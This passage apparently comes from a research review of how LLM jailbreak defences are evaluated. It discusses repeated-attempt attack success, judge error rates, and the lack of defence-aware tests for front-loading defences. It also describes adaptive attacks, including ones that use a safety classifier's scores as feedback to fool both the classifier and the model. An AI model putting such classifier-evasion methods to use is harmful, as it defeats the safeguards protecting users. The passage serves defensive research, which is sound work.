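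More tries can also change which attack looks strongest. On GPT-4.1-mini, one attack was weaker than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 tries, it had succeeded on 92.6% of the requests, compared with 75.2% for the other attack. Comparisons of front-loading defences usually use single-try success rates, which would have ranked these two attacks in the opposite order.

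Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If its errors were independent, a judge that wrongly marks 1% of safe responses as harmful would report at least one false success in 39% of sets of 50 safe responses. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a more extreme case from repeating harmful requests unchanged. The success rate was 100% when measured by a search for refusal phrases, 50% by a model judge, and 42% by an informal check by hand. Even the 42% figure shows that one refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

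In the sampling test in *ShallowDefend*, no version of the models, trained or untrained, gave a harmful reply to more than 9% of the harmful requests in 12 tries. These requests were not disguised, so the result is weak evidence about repeated jailbreaks.

### Front-loading defences still to be tested

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of POSD, Prefix Guidance, D-STT or SAID in which attackers chose or designed their attacks with the defence in mind. The ShallowDefend paper lists adaptive attackers as an open limitation. Its test of a forced decision doesn't address this limitation, because an attacker who controls only the user's messages can't write the decision directly.

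Several other defences, including SafeKey, have been tested against attacks in which a second model keeps revising the prompt. This is an intermediate test because the attacks adapt to what the defended model does but don't use knowledge of how the defence works. They succeeded up to 89% of the time against Intention Analysis, whose instructions a jailbreak can also override. They also did better than the average attack against Chain-of-Guardrail and Answer-Then-Check.

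The probe that Zhang and colleagues use to check a response partway through should also be tested by attackers who know about it. Nasr and colleagues tested four classifiers, each alongside a model. Attackers who used the classifier's scores as feedback fooled both it and the model more than 90% of the time in three of the four cases. Such feedback would be harder to get from a probe inside a company's system than from one in an open-weight model.

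POSD's designers could run a basic defence-aware test with the 15 attacks, including their own, and 520 harmful requests they already had. They would run every combination with POSD switched on, pick the most successful attack for each request, and run that attack again to get a fair score. This would take 8,320 responses per model, fewer than the 10,000 that Zhou and Wang generated for a single prompt.
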